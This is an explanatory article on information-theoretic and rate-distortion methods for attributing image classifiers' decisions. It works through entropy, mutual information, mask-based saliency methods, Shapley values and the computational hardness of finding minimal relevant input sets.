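# Explaining model decisions by noise: information-theoretic and rate-distortion methods

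## How noise limits information, and how to count it

Attribution methods explain one decision of a trained model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. For an image, the scores form an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. One family of these methods computes the scores by replacing parts of the input, or of the model's internal activations, with random noise and finding how much of the original must remain for the decision to stay the same. Depending on the method, the result is a number of pixels, the strength of noise that can be added without changing the decision, or a number of bits. The measure in bits comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

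A user may want to know which regions of a photograph a classifier needed to name the objects in it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a photo of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard image classifier of the time, also found a cow. They multiplied the photo by many random masks, each of which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, the share of its original value that is kept. They recorded the probability of "cow" for each masked photo and averaged the masks, weighting each mask by the probability it produced. The resulting map was highest on the black sheep, and they suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

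In this procedure a mask value of 0 turns a pixel black, but a classifier can react to a black patch as it would to any other shape. The noise methods instead draw the replacement at random from a chosen probability distribution, the reference noise. A component x with mask value m becomes m·x + (1−m)·ε, where ε is a fresh random draw. At m = 1 the component stays intact, and at m = 0 only noise remains. In between, the rest of the model receives a blurred value from which x cannot be recovered exactly. Noise is not a neutral replacement either, but it lets us compute how much information about x still gets through.

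### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is before anyone has seen it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that takes ten values with equal probability has an entropy of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

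The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions P and Q over the same values:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from P with a code built for Q instead of one built for P. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

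Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the average number of bits that Z gives about X. One way to write it is as a drop in entropy, H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. Suppose X is a fair coin and a noisy line flips the result 11% of the time. The receiver's remaining uncertainty is about half a bit, so half a bit gets through. At a flip rate of 50% nothing does. Attribution methods rely on a second way of writing the same quantity:

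I(X;Z) = average over x of KL(P(Z|x)‖P(Z))

For each input x, we measure the divergence between the distribution of Z that x produces and the distribution of Z over all inputs, then average these divergences. The bit-counting methods draw the individual terms of this average on a map.

### Rate and distortion

Shannon also asked how far one can compress a signal when the copy does not have to be perfect. The rate is the number of bits per message in the compressed description. The distortion is the expected error of the copy under a chosen error measure. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information between signal and copy among all schemes whose expected distortion is at most D. For a normally distributed signal with variance 1 and squared error, R(D) = ½ log₂(1/D) when D is at most 1. An expected error of 1/2 therefore requires half a bit, and 1/16 two bits.

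The choice of distortion function, which measures the error, determines which features of a signal matter. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give the example of speech. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude below that of the sound wave, so a listener can discard nearly all of the signal if they need only the words, but not if they want to identify the speaker. Explanation methods measure the error at the model's output. For instance, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, define the rate as the number of input components that are kept and the distortion as half the expected squared change in the classifier's score.

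Tishby and colleagues (1999) define relevant information as information about a second variable Y, such as the label. Their information bottleneck method compresses the input X into Z by minimising I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), so that Z holds few bits about the input and many about the label, with β setting the trade-off. The distortion function does not have to be chosen in advance. It follows from the solution and equals KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)), the divergence between the label probabilities given the original input and those given the compressed version. Both mutual informations are generally intractable for a deep network, so *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces them with bounds on which a network can train. With a decoder q(y|z) and a fixed reference distribution r(z), the loss is the average of −log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)). The first term is the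 usual classification cross-entropy, and the average KL divergence in the second is an upper bound on I(Z;X). A larger β therefore forces more compression in the 2016 loss, whereas it preserves more detail in the 1999 objective.

In an early experiment, Alemi and colleagues trained a small network with a noisy middle layer of 256 units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Once β rose past about 0.01, the mutual information fell below the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten digits apart, and the error rate rose sharply. The best networks kept far more than this minimum, with a bound on their mutual information somewhere between 10 and 100 bits. Their error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for a plain network. Mutual information can far exceed the few bits in the label because it includes all the information that passes from the input.

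Varying β does not always recover every trade-off between compression and prediction. According to *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018), it fails whenever Y is a deterministic function of X, which includes the case where Y is a classifier's decision and X is its input. The result concerns the exact objective over a distribution of inputs, so it does not transfer directly to a method that fits a mask to one image with a cross-entropy loss. It is still a reason not to assume that a sweep over β finds every useful mask.

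### Why the count needs noise

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same activations. This makes mutual information a poor measure of what a layer holds. A real number has infinitely many digits, and a strictly increasing activation function preserves the information in all of them, however close together it squeezes the values. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that with continuously distributed inputs and activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU, the mutual information between input and layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights.

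On a finite dataset, the mutual information is finite but no more useful. If the network maps N distinct images to N distinct activations, the mutual information is log N, whatever the network has learned. ReLU, the activation function that sets negative values to zero, can map different inputs to exactly the same activations. The mutual information may then be below log N, but it can stay constant over ranges of weights and jump between them, which gives gradient-based training a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

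*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed how this had misled earlier work. Other researchers had sorted each neuron's output into bins, computed the mutual information from the bins, and watched it change during training. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated this with several bin widths on a small network with 4,096 inputs. As the bins narrowed, the curves converged to the entropy of the dataset, ln 4,096, which is about 8.3 nats or 12 bits. The true mutual information could not change during training, so the changes in the earlier curves came from the binning.

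Noise wipes out the fine digits of a neuron's output. When Goldfeld and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, the mutual information became finite and began to depend on the weights. They interpret it as roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable through the noise. Their smallest example has one tanh neuron and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, with only 3 in the second class. While the four outputs are far apart relative to the noise, the neuron carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits if the inputs are equally likely. Training then pushes the first three outputs against the lower limit of tanh, where they overlap, so only two groups remain and the neuron carries 0.81 bits.

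Without noise, mutual information has a second defect. It stays the same under every invertible transformation, so a layer that separates two classes by a wide gap counts the same as one that interleaves them. Amjad and Geiger show in a small example that adding a little uniform noise is enough to favour the layer with the gap.

The number of bits now depends on the amount of noise, and so does the network's behaviour. The MNIST networks of Goldfeld and colleagues made on average 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. Those networks were trained with the noise, so the bits describe them as they normally run. An attribution method that adds noise after training counts the bits in a noisy version of the network that was not trained to run that way, and the original network may use information that the noisy version does not.

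### One activation, worked through

Let r be one activation inside a network, standardised over many images to mean 0 and variance 1. Mix it with standard normal noise ε that is independent of r:

z = λr + (1−λ)ε

Here λ is the mask value. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses this mixture in a bottleneck inserted into a trained image classifier. For a given r, z is normal with mean μ = λr and standard deviation σ = 1−λ. The reference is N(0,1), the distribution of z when only noise remains.

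The divergence is the average of ln p(z) − ln q(z) over draws from p, where p is the density of N(μ,σ²) and q that of N(0,1). Apart from a constant that cancels, ln p(z) is −ln σ − (z−μ)²/(2σ²) and ln q(z) is −z²/2. Under p, the average of (z−μ)² is σ² and the average of z² is σ² + μ². The divergence is therefore ½(σ² + μ² − 1) − ln σ, and putting in μ and σ gives, in nats,

KL = ½[(1−λ)² + λ²r² − 1] − ln(1−λ)

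At λ = 0.5 this comes to 0.46 bits for r = 0 and 1.18 bits for r = 2. The same mask value therefore gives more bits for an unusual activation than for a typical one. An activation at its average still contributes some information, because z then stays closer to zero than pure noise would.

Averaging over images replaces r² with 1 and gives 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5. If r is normally distributed, the true mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + λ²/(1−λ)²), which is 0.50 bits. The extra 0.14 bits is the divergence between the normal distribution of z over all images, which has variance λ² + (1−λ)² = 0.5, and the normal reference distribution, which has variance 1. Tishby and colleagues prove a general lemma that the average divergence is smallest, and equals the mutual information, only when the reference is the true overall distribution of z. Schulz and colleagues add that in a real network the mask also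 varies with the image, which can shift the mean and variance of z further from those of the reference. They accept the error because it is always an overestimate.

| λ | KL at r = 0 (bits) | KL at r = 2 (bits) | Average KL (bits) | True mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 | 3.19 | 3.18 |
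| 0.99 | 5.92 | 8.75 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

For a single normally distributed activation, the surplus never exceeds 0.14 bits. Relative to the true value, it is largest for weak signals, where the average KL approaches three times the true value as λ goes to zero. Summing over many activations increases the overestimate, since neighbouring activations often carry the same information. Two identical copies of r, each with its own noise at λ = 0.5, together give 0.79 bits about r, while their average KL terms sum to 1.28 bits.

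As λ approaches 1, the term −ln(1−λ) grows without limit, so the information count becomes infinite, as it is in a network without noise. Going from λ = 0.99 to λ = 0.999 adds about 3.3 bits but hardly changes what the next layer receives. Differences among the highest scores on a map measured in bits may therefore reflect how close to 1 the fitting procedure pushed the mask.

A separate experiment is needed to check whether the high-scoring regions are the ones the model needs. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues sets pixels to a constant value in order of decreasing score and records the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed. A fast drop, and hence a small area under the curve, is evidence in favor of the map. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a fast rise and a large area are evidence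 in the map's favor.

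## Choosing what to measure, and how the choices relate to learned masks

Most methods that explain a decision with noise solve versions of one optimisation problem. They search for a mask that keeps little of the signal and still leaves the model's output nearly unchanged. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, give the problem a general form:

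minimise over m: average over v of d( f(x), f(m⊙x + (1−m)⊙v) ) + β · price(m)

Here f is the model, x is the input, m is the mask, v is a sample of the replacement signal, d is the distortion, and ⊙ is componentwise multiplication. A larger trade-off weight β makes the mask keep less of the signal. Kolek and colleagues penalize ‖m‖₁, the sum of all mask values.

A concrete method fixes four things. It applies the mask either to the input or to the activations of a hidden layer. It fills the gaps with a constant, random noise, a blurred copy of the image, or plausible content from a generative model. It prices the kept signal by counting components, adding up mask values or counting bits. Finally, it either fits a new mask to every input by gradient descent or uses a trained selector, a second network that outputs the mask in one pass. (A related group of methods leaves out the price and searches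 for the largest noise that each component tolerates.)

The distortion can also be measured in more than one way. For a classifier, Kolek and colleagues list the squared change in the predicted class's raw score and the squared change in its probability, which the network computes from the raw scores of all classes with the softmax function. If masking shifts every raw score by the same amount, the first measure registers a change but the second does not. Both penalise a masked image that scores higher than the original. The mask methods of 2017 to 2019 reward a high score, so they may return a region on which the model is more confident than on the whole image.

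### Mask methods from 2017 to 2019

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define two objectives. Write x_m for the image after masking and f_c for the score of class c:

deletion: minimise β‖1−m‖₁ + f_c(x_m)

preservation: minimise β‖m‖₁ − f_c(x_m)

In the deletion objective, ‖1−m‖₁ is the amount of image removed, so the solution is the smallest removal that makes the class score drop sharply. The preservation objective finds the smallest region that is enough for a high score. This second objective is the general template with the score in place of the distortion.

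Such a mask is an explicit edit to the image, so anyone can check it by running the model on the edited image. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a photo of a truck in which an earlier attribution method had highlighted the rear bumper. Perturbing a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas perturbing a box based on their own mask lowered it significantly.

Gradient descent on these objectives easily finds masks that fool the classifier without removing the object. In one photo the optimised mask left a pole in place and drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. Constant and noise replacements produce such artifacts more easily than blur, since they can create hard edges. Fong and Vedaldi therefore fit a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarge it, shift it randomly by a few pixels during fitting, and add a penalty on differences between neighbouring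 mask values:

minimise β₁‖1−m‖₁ + β₂ Σ|∇m|³ + average over shifts of f_c(x_m)

They fitted each mask in 300 gradient steps, using blur as the replacement and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, as the model.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, worked on the same problem in parallel. They distinguish the smallest sufficient region, which alone allows a confident classification, from the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one. The two can look very different. In a photo of seals, the sufficient region was a small patch with part of one seal's face and its whiskers, and the classifier was over 90% confident on it. The destroying region was much larger, because it had to cover all the evidence for seals. Their objective asks one mask to do both jobs:

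minimise β₁TV(m) + β₂ mean(m) − log f_c(x_m) + β₃ f_c(x_{1−m})^0.3

TV, the total variation, sums the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. The logarithmic term rewards a high class probability when only the region selected by the mask is kept, and the final term penalises any class probability that remains when the mask is inverted.

Dabkowski and Gal trained a selector on this objective instead of fitting each image separately. They used 250,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and trained a separate selector for each classifier. Once trained, a selector could process more than a hundred images per second. During training, the replacement was a blurred copy of the image half of the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise, so that the selector could not adapt to a single kind of replacement. In 30% of cases, they also requested a class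 other than the image's label and applied only the area penalty. Without this step, the selector always masked the dominant object, whatever class was requested. Dabkowski and Gal concede that a selector could in theory still learn masks that fool the classifier, but they consider this hard in practice.

All these objectives add up quantities that have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that a class score, an area and a measure of roughness are not commensurate. Different weights give different masks, and nothing says which mask is the right one. They therefore fix the area in advance as a fraction a of the N pixels:

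m_a = the mask that maximises f_c(x_m), subject to ‖m‖₁ = aN and m smooth

The explanation is the mask with the smallest area a that reaches a chosen score, such as the score of the original image. To enforce the area, the procedure sorts the mask values and penalises their distance from a list of zeros followed by ones, with the number of ones set by a. It keeps each mask smooth by building it from a coarser one with an operator that limits how fast values can change between pixels.

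For one image, preserving about 15% of the area gave a higher score than preserving the whole image, and blurring a region of about 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. However, the procedure is slow because it takes 1,600 gradient steps for each of six areas from 5% to 80%, or 9,600 steps per image.

Fong and colleagues argue that one such mask describes a whole family of perturbations, since no smaller mask reaches the threshold. But we can rule out smaller masks only within the smooth family, and only if gradient descent found the best mask at every area, which is not guaranteed. Testing only six areas also leaves the exact minimum unknown. They extended the method to hidden layers, where the mask selects channels instead of regions.

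### Mask size against bits

Macdonald and colleagues measure a mask by its size, while Schulz and colleagues, who put the noise in a hidden layer, measure it in bits. A mask value of 0.5 always adds 0.5 to the size. In the worked example of one activation r, the same value adds 0.46 bits if the activation is average (r = 0) and 1.18 bits if it is unusual (r = 2).

The two measures can therefore rank regions differently. Two average activations with a mask value of 0.5 together contribute 0.92 bits, less than one activation at r = 2 with the same mask value, although by size they count twice as much. Maps of mask values and bits from the same fit can also disagree. If the fit ends with a mask value of 0.5 on an average activation and 0.4 on one at r = 2, the average activation ranks higher by mask value but lower in bits (0.46 against 0.74).

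A bright spot on a map in bits may mean that the region is needed for the model's decision, or that the region is unusual for the dataset and the mask kept a moderate part of it. Plotting the mask values next to the bits distinguishes the two cases without extra computation. If all activations are about equally unusual, the two maps rank regions in nearly the same order.

Penalties on size and on bits also differ at the ends of the mask scale. For a small mask value m, the formula for one activation reduces to about m²(1 + r²/2) nats, so at r = 0, raising m from 0 to 0.01 adds about 0.0001 nats, and raising it by the same amount again adds three times as much. Each of these steps adds 0.01 to the size penalty. Under a size penalty, a component therefore stays at exactly 0 if a small increase from 0 improves the output by less than it adds to the penalty. Under a penalty in bits, that first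 increase adds almost nothing, so we should expect a faint background of small nonzero values in the fitted mask. At the other end, a size penalty allows a component to remain fully intact, which would make a penalty in bits infinite.

The information a mask lets through can be measured in bits only if the replacement is random noise. If the replacement is a fixed colour, the original pixel can be recovered exactly wherever the mask is above 0, by subtracting the colour's share and rescaling. A mask of 0.1 over the whole image therefore has a small size but removes no information in Shannon's sense. The classifier may still fail on such a faint image, so the mask gives some indication of its sensitivity to contrast.

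Neither size nor bits depend on how the kept components are arranged. In a 4 × 4 grid of equally unusual pixels, a checkerboard and a solid half both keep eight pixels and the same number of bits, but the total variation used by Dabkowski and Gal is 24 for the checkerboard and 4 for the solid half. A smoothness penalty thus excludes scattered masks, which are hard to read and often adversarial. It also builds in an assumption about the model, because a classifier that relies on thin lines or scattered texture still gets a map of smooth blobs. Readers can't tell from the map alone that this has happened.

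A fixed area makes masks comparable across images and models, because every mask keeps the same share of the picture. The sorting penalty of Fong and colleagues also pushes mask values towards 0 or 1, so few pixels remain half-visible. A weighted penalty on size or bits neither makes masks comparable in this way nor pushes their values towards 0 or 1.

### Explanation by removal and mutual information

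Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. Let u(S) be the class score when only the features in S remain, and D the set of all features. In this notation Dabkowski and Gal's masks maximise

u(S) − γ·u(D∖S) − β|S|

where |S| is the number of features in S. Setting γ to 0 gives the preservation objective of Fong and Vedaldi, and keeping only the term with D∖S and the price gives their deletion objective.

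Covert and colleagues count a feature as removed only if its value can no longer affect the result. Blurring does not meet this standard, because a blurred image still depends on the original pixels, and a large object such as a mountain remains visible. Mask values between 0 and 1 do not meet it either, and their framework uses them only to make the search over sets of features tractable.

They argue for removing features using the conditional distribution. The model's output for a partial input x_S is then the average of f(X) over all inputs X that agree with x on S, weighted by how often they occur. Covert and colleagues prove that this is the only way to extend a classifier to partial inputs that obeys the laws of probability and matches the data distribution.

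With this kind of removal, some scores become mutual informations. Let Z be a label drawn at random from the model's output probabilities for X. The average output for the partial input, F(x_S), is then p(Z|x_S), and the cross-entropy between the full output and the partial one, averaged over the dataset, is H(Z|X_S). Since I(Z;X_S) = H(Z) − H(Z|X_S), and H(Z) does not depend on S, the set with the lowest average cross-entropy carries the most information about the model's output.

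This derivation requires conditional removal, a cross-entropy loss and an average over the dataset, but not an accurate model. Extending the result to the true label Y also requires assuming that the model is optimal, meaning it outputs the true probabilities p(Y|x). Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rarely holds.

For a single image, the corresponding quantities are terms of an average. The loss against the model's own output is the KL divergence between the full and the partial output, up to a constant. For an optimal model, the loss against the correct label y gives the pointwise mutual information log₂[p(y|x_S)/p(y)], also up to a constant. If 10% of all images show a cow, a region that raises the probability of a cow to 80% contributes 3 bits, and one that lowers it to 5% contributes −1 bit.

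These bits measure information about the label, so their average cannot exceed the label's entropy. Schulz and colleagues measure information about the activations, which the label's entropy does not limit, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

Noise drawn independently of the kept pixels satisfies the condition only if the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the same point more generally about removal rules, noting that independent and conditional replacement agree only for mutually independent features. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, so the size of a mask fitted with independent noise can't be interpreted in bits in this way.

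Conditional removal can also mislead anyone who wants to know which features the model uses. Suppose a model outputs its first feature and ignores the second, and in the data the second is always a copy of the first. If we keep only the second feature and fill in the first conditionally, we recover the original output, so the unused feature appears sufficient. If we replace the first with independent noise instead, the second appears useless, which is correct for this model. In an image, a generative model might fill a cow-shaped hole in a pasture with a cow, and the pasture alone would then appear sufficient for a prediction that depends on the cow.

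Covert and colleagues accept this objection and suggest other removal rules for users who care about the model's mechanism. Independent noise is one of them, but it produces images unlike any in the training data. Kolek and colleagues warn that an explanation may then depend on model behavior that training never shaped. Independent noise is still the more direct test of which image regions a model relies on, provided that the result holds under several kinds of noise.

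### One mask or Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For an explanation, the players are the d features and the proceeds are the change in the model's output from no features to all of them. The share of feature i is

φ_i = (1/d) Σ_S [u(S∪{i}) − u(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

where S runs over all sets without i and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size. The formula averages the effect of adding feature i over every possible context. The shares add up to the total change in output, which mask values do not.

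A model with two features shows what each approach leaves out. Suppose the class score is 1 if at least one feature is present and 0 otherwise. Each feature has a Shapley value of ½, the smallest sufficient set contains only one feature, chosen arbitrarily, and the smallest destroying set contains both. If the score is instead 1 only when both features are present, the Shapley values are still ½ each, but the smallest sufficient set contains both features and the smallest destroying set contains only one.

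Shapley values thus cannot distinguish a redundant pair of features from a pair in which each is indispensable, whereas running preservation and deletion separately can. With a small enough area penalty, Dabkowski and Gal's combined objective selects both features in either case, so it also loses the distinction. A single preservation mask, by contrast, may show only one of two equally good regions and lead the reader to think that the model ignores the other.

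Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary because it reflects each feature's effect in all contexts, and they warn that methods that select a set of features may pick only one member of a correlated group. Kolek and colleagues argue against the additive view for images. They say a single pixel has no interpretable meaning, so a set of relevant components is the better target. Their argument is persuasive for pixels but much less so for a table with twenty named columns.

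The amount of computation is not a reason to prefer either Shapley values or learned masks, since neither approach is exact in practice. With 50 features, an exact Shapley value can require about 10¹⁵ model evaluations, and an exhaustive search for the best set of 10 features requires about 10¹⁰. Shapley methods therefore sample subsets, and mask methods use gradient descent, which may not find the best mask.

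### Matching the quantity to the question

Different choices lead to different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the assumptions behind a map with the map. For a mask, these include at least the replacement, the distortion measure, the penalty and its weight, and any smoothing.

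The table lists the compute used by each procedure as published. Each gradient step requires at least one forward and one backward pass through the model.

| Question asked | Quantity to use | Cost in model runs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which small region is enough for the decision? | Size of a preservation mask | 1,600 gradient steps per area, 9,600 for six areas | Shows one of several sufficient regions |
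| Which region can the decision not do without? | Size of a deletion mask | 300 gradient steps | Mask fools the model instead of removing evidence |
| How much information about each region reaches the later layers? | Bits at a hidden layer | 100 noisy runs, in 10 gradient steps | Unusual activations score high at the same mask value |
| How much does each named feature contribute? | Shapley values | Up to 2^d exactly, fewer with sampling | Hides whether features are redundant or jointly needed |
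| How much do these features say about the output across a dataset? | Mutual information with conditional removal | At least one run per image, feature set and fill-in, plus a generative model | Credits features that the model does not use |
| Where is the evidence in thousands of images or in video? | Mask from a trained selector | One selector pass per image, after training on 250,000 images | Selector's own errors appear as the model's reasons |

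## Finding the smallest part of the input that keeps the prediction

Suppose Alice has a photo that a classifier labels "monkey", and she can send Bob only a limited number of its pixels. Bob fills the gaps with random values and runs the same classifier. Alice should choose the pixels that keep his result closest to hers. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, use this example to illustrate Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE), which Macdonald and colleagues introduced in 2019.

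### Relevant sets and the rate-distortion function

Let x be an input with d components, Φ(x) the classifier's score for the predicted class, and S a set of components. We build a random input y that equals x on S and takes its other components from the reference noise. In this notation, the distortion of S is

D(S) = ½ · average over y of [Φ(x) − Φ(y)]²

The rate-distortion function is the size of the smallest set whose distortion stays within a tolerance ε:

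R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }

Keeping every component gives zero distortion, so R(ε) never exceeds d. R(ε) shares its name with Shannon's rate-distortion function, which counts bits and allows any random encoding of the signal. In RDE, Alice sends each component either exactly or not at all, so R(ε) is a step function that takes only whole-number values.

If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the squared change is 1 when the decision flips and 0 otherwise, so D(S) is half the probability of a flip. Macdonald and colleagues call S a δ-relevant set if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ, that is, if D(S) ≤ (1−δ)/2. A 0.9-relevant set therefore has a distortion of at most 0.05.

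With continuous scores, the size of the distortion does not determine whether the decision changes. A drop from 0.99 to 0.60 gives a distortion of 0.076 and may leave the decision unchanged, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 gives a distortion of only 0.0002 but flips a two-class decision. Showing that a region keeps the decision therefore requires counting the flips directly.

For example, suppose Φ = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) and the input is (1,1,1), so Φ = 1. A fair coin flip replaces each removed component.

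| Components kept | Probability that the output stays 1 | D(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| {1} | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| {2} or {3} | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {1,2} or {1,3} | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 0 |

If nothing is kept, x₁ is 1 with probability 1/2 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1 with probability 3/4, so both conditions hold with probability 3/8. From the table, R(ε) is 2 when ε < 1/8, 1 when 1/8 ≤ ε < 5/16, and 0 when ε ≥ 5/16.

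At zero tolerance there are two smallest sets, {1,2} and {1,3}, because x₂ and x₃ play identical roles. An algorithm may return either. How much a component reduces the distortion also depends on which others we keep. For example, adding x₃ to {1} removes all the remaining distortion, but adding it to {2} removes none.

### Why no fast algorithm can guarantee the smallest set

A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, which form about 10²³⁶ possible subsets, too many to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) prove that no shortcut works in general. They study binary inputs, fair-coin noise and classifiers written as Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such circuits, so the result also applies to neural networks.

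The problem is to decide whether a δ-relevant set with at most k components exists for a given classifier and input. For 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, this problem is complete for NP^PP, which means that it belongs to this class and is as hard as any other problem in it. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions we can check quickly. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes a logical formula true. PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. In NP^PP, we search over candidates as in NP, but checking each candidate is itself a PP problem.

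Membership in NP^PP is easy to show, because the candidates are the sets S and the check is whether the decision stays the same often enough. To prove hardness, Wäldchen and colleagues reduce from E-MAJ-SAT, which was already known to be NP^PP-complete. The problem is to decide whether we can set the first k variables of a formula so that more than half of the assignments to the remaining variables make it true.

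E-MAJ-SAT lets us set each of the first k variables to 0 or 1, whereas a relevant set can only keep a variable's given value or randomise it. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore duplicate each of these k variables, giving the original the value 0 and the copy the value 1. Keeping the original stands for choosing 0, and keeping the copy stands for choosing 1. Whenever an original and its copy disagree, an extra coin flip determines whether the output is inverted. The output is then true exactly half of the time, so these cases don't affect the majority, and the answer depends only on the cases in which all pairs agree. Two further steps change the threshold from one half to δ and make it pointless to keep any variables outside the duplicated pairs.

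Most users would accept a set somewhat larger than the smallest one, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α between 0 and 1. Keeping all d components always gives a set within a factor of d, so by this theorem a polynomial-time algorithm can barely improve on that trivial guarantee.

The proof turns a SAT formula into a classifier whose smallest relevant set is either tiny or huge. For a formula with 10 variables and δ = 0.9, it replaces each variable with the AND of 7 new ones, then joins the whole formula by OR to a single AND of 10,001 further variables. The input to explain sets all 10,071 variables to 1.

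Suppose some assignment makes the formula true. We keep the seven copies of every variable that is 1 in that assignment and randomise everything else. Each variable that should be 0 is then the AND of seven coin flips, so it is 1 with probability 1/128. The formula receives the right assignment with probability at least 1 − 10/128 ≈ 0.92, and keeping at most 70 components is enough.

If no assignment works, only the long AND can produce a 1. Randomising any one of its inputs halves the probability of a 1, so we must keep all 10,001. An algorithm that always found a set at most 100 times the minimum size could tell the two cases apart and so solve SAT. A longer AND widens the gap, which gives the factor in the theorem.

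Wäldchen and colleagues also consider a relaxed version in which the algorithm only has to distinguish δ-relevant sets from sets that are not even (δ−γ)-relevant. Checking a candidate set with 2 ln 3/γ² random fill-ins then gives the correct answer at least two thirds of the time. For γ = 0.1, that is 220 runs of the classifier, and by the same bound 922 runs reduce the chance of error to 1%. The search over sets, however, remains as hard to approximate as before.

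These are worst-case results about networks built from logical formulas. Wäldchen and colleagues stress this, and note that people routinely solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. A trained image classifier may be far easier to explain than these networks, for instance because neighbouring pixels have similar effects. Neither 2019 paper proves that it is, so whether a heuristic works on photographs has to be tested experimentally.

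One can test whether a region is enough to keep the prediction with a few hundred runs of the network, whatever method produced the region. Showing that no smaller region is enough requires an exhaustive search or a proof for the particular network. An exhaustive search is possible on a coarse grid. An image cut into 16 regions has 65,536 sets of regions, so testing each set with 220 runs takes about 14 million runs. Some of the smallest sets that pass will have passed by luck, so one can then retest them with more samples.

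### Decision trees and averages over a dataset

Researchers later looked for models that make the problem easier. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf labelled with a class. If the features are independent, we can compute the exact probability that the prediction stays the same by adding up the probabilities of the leaves with the predicted class. This removes the PP part of the problem, and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that for trees the decision problem drops from NP^PP to NP.

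The search over sets is still hard. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding the smallest δ-relevant set is hard for every fixed δ above 0, and that finding a δ-relevant set that contains no smaller one is hard when δ is allowed to be below 1. At δ = 1, a simple algorithm finds a set of the second kind in polynomial time. According to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), even approximating the minimum size for a tree is hard under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

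The break occurs at δ = 1 because adding components to a set that guarantees the decision preserves the guarantee. We can therefore start with all components and drop them one by one for as long as the guarantee holds. When δ is below 1, keeping more of the input can make the decision less likely to stay the same.

Consider a classifier that outputs 1 unless exactly two of its three inputs are 1, and take the input (1,1,1). If we keep none of the inputs fixed, the output is 1 in 5 of the 8 possible cases. If we fix one or two inputs, it is 1 half of the time, and if we fix all three, it is always 1. Suppose we require the output to stay 1 with probability at least δ = 0.6. The empty set and the full set meet this requirement, but no set of one or two inputs does. A search that starts from the full set and removes one input at a time therefore stops immediately and returns all three inputs,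 although none are needed.

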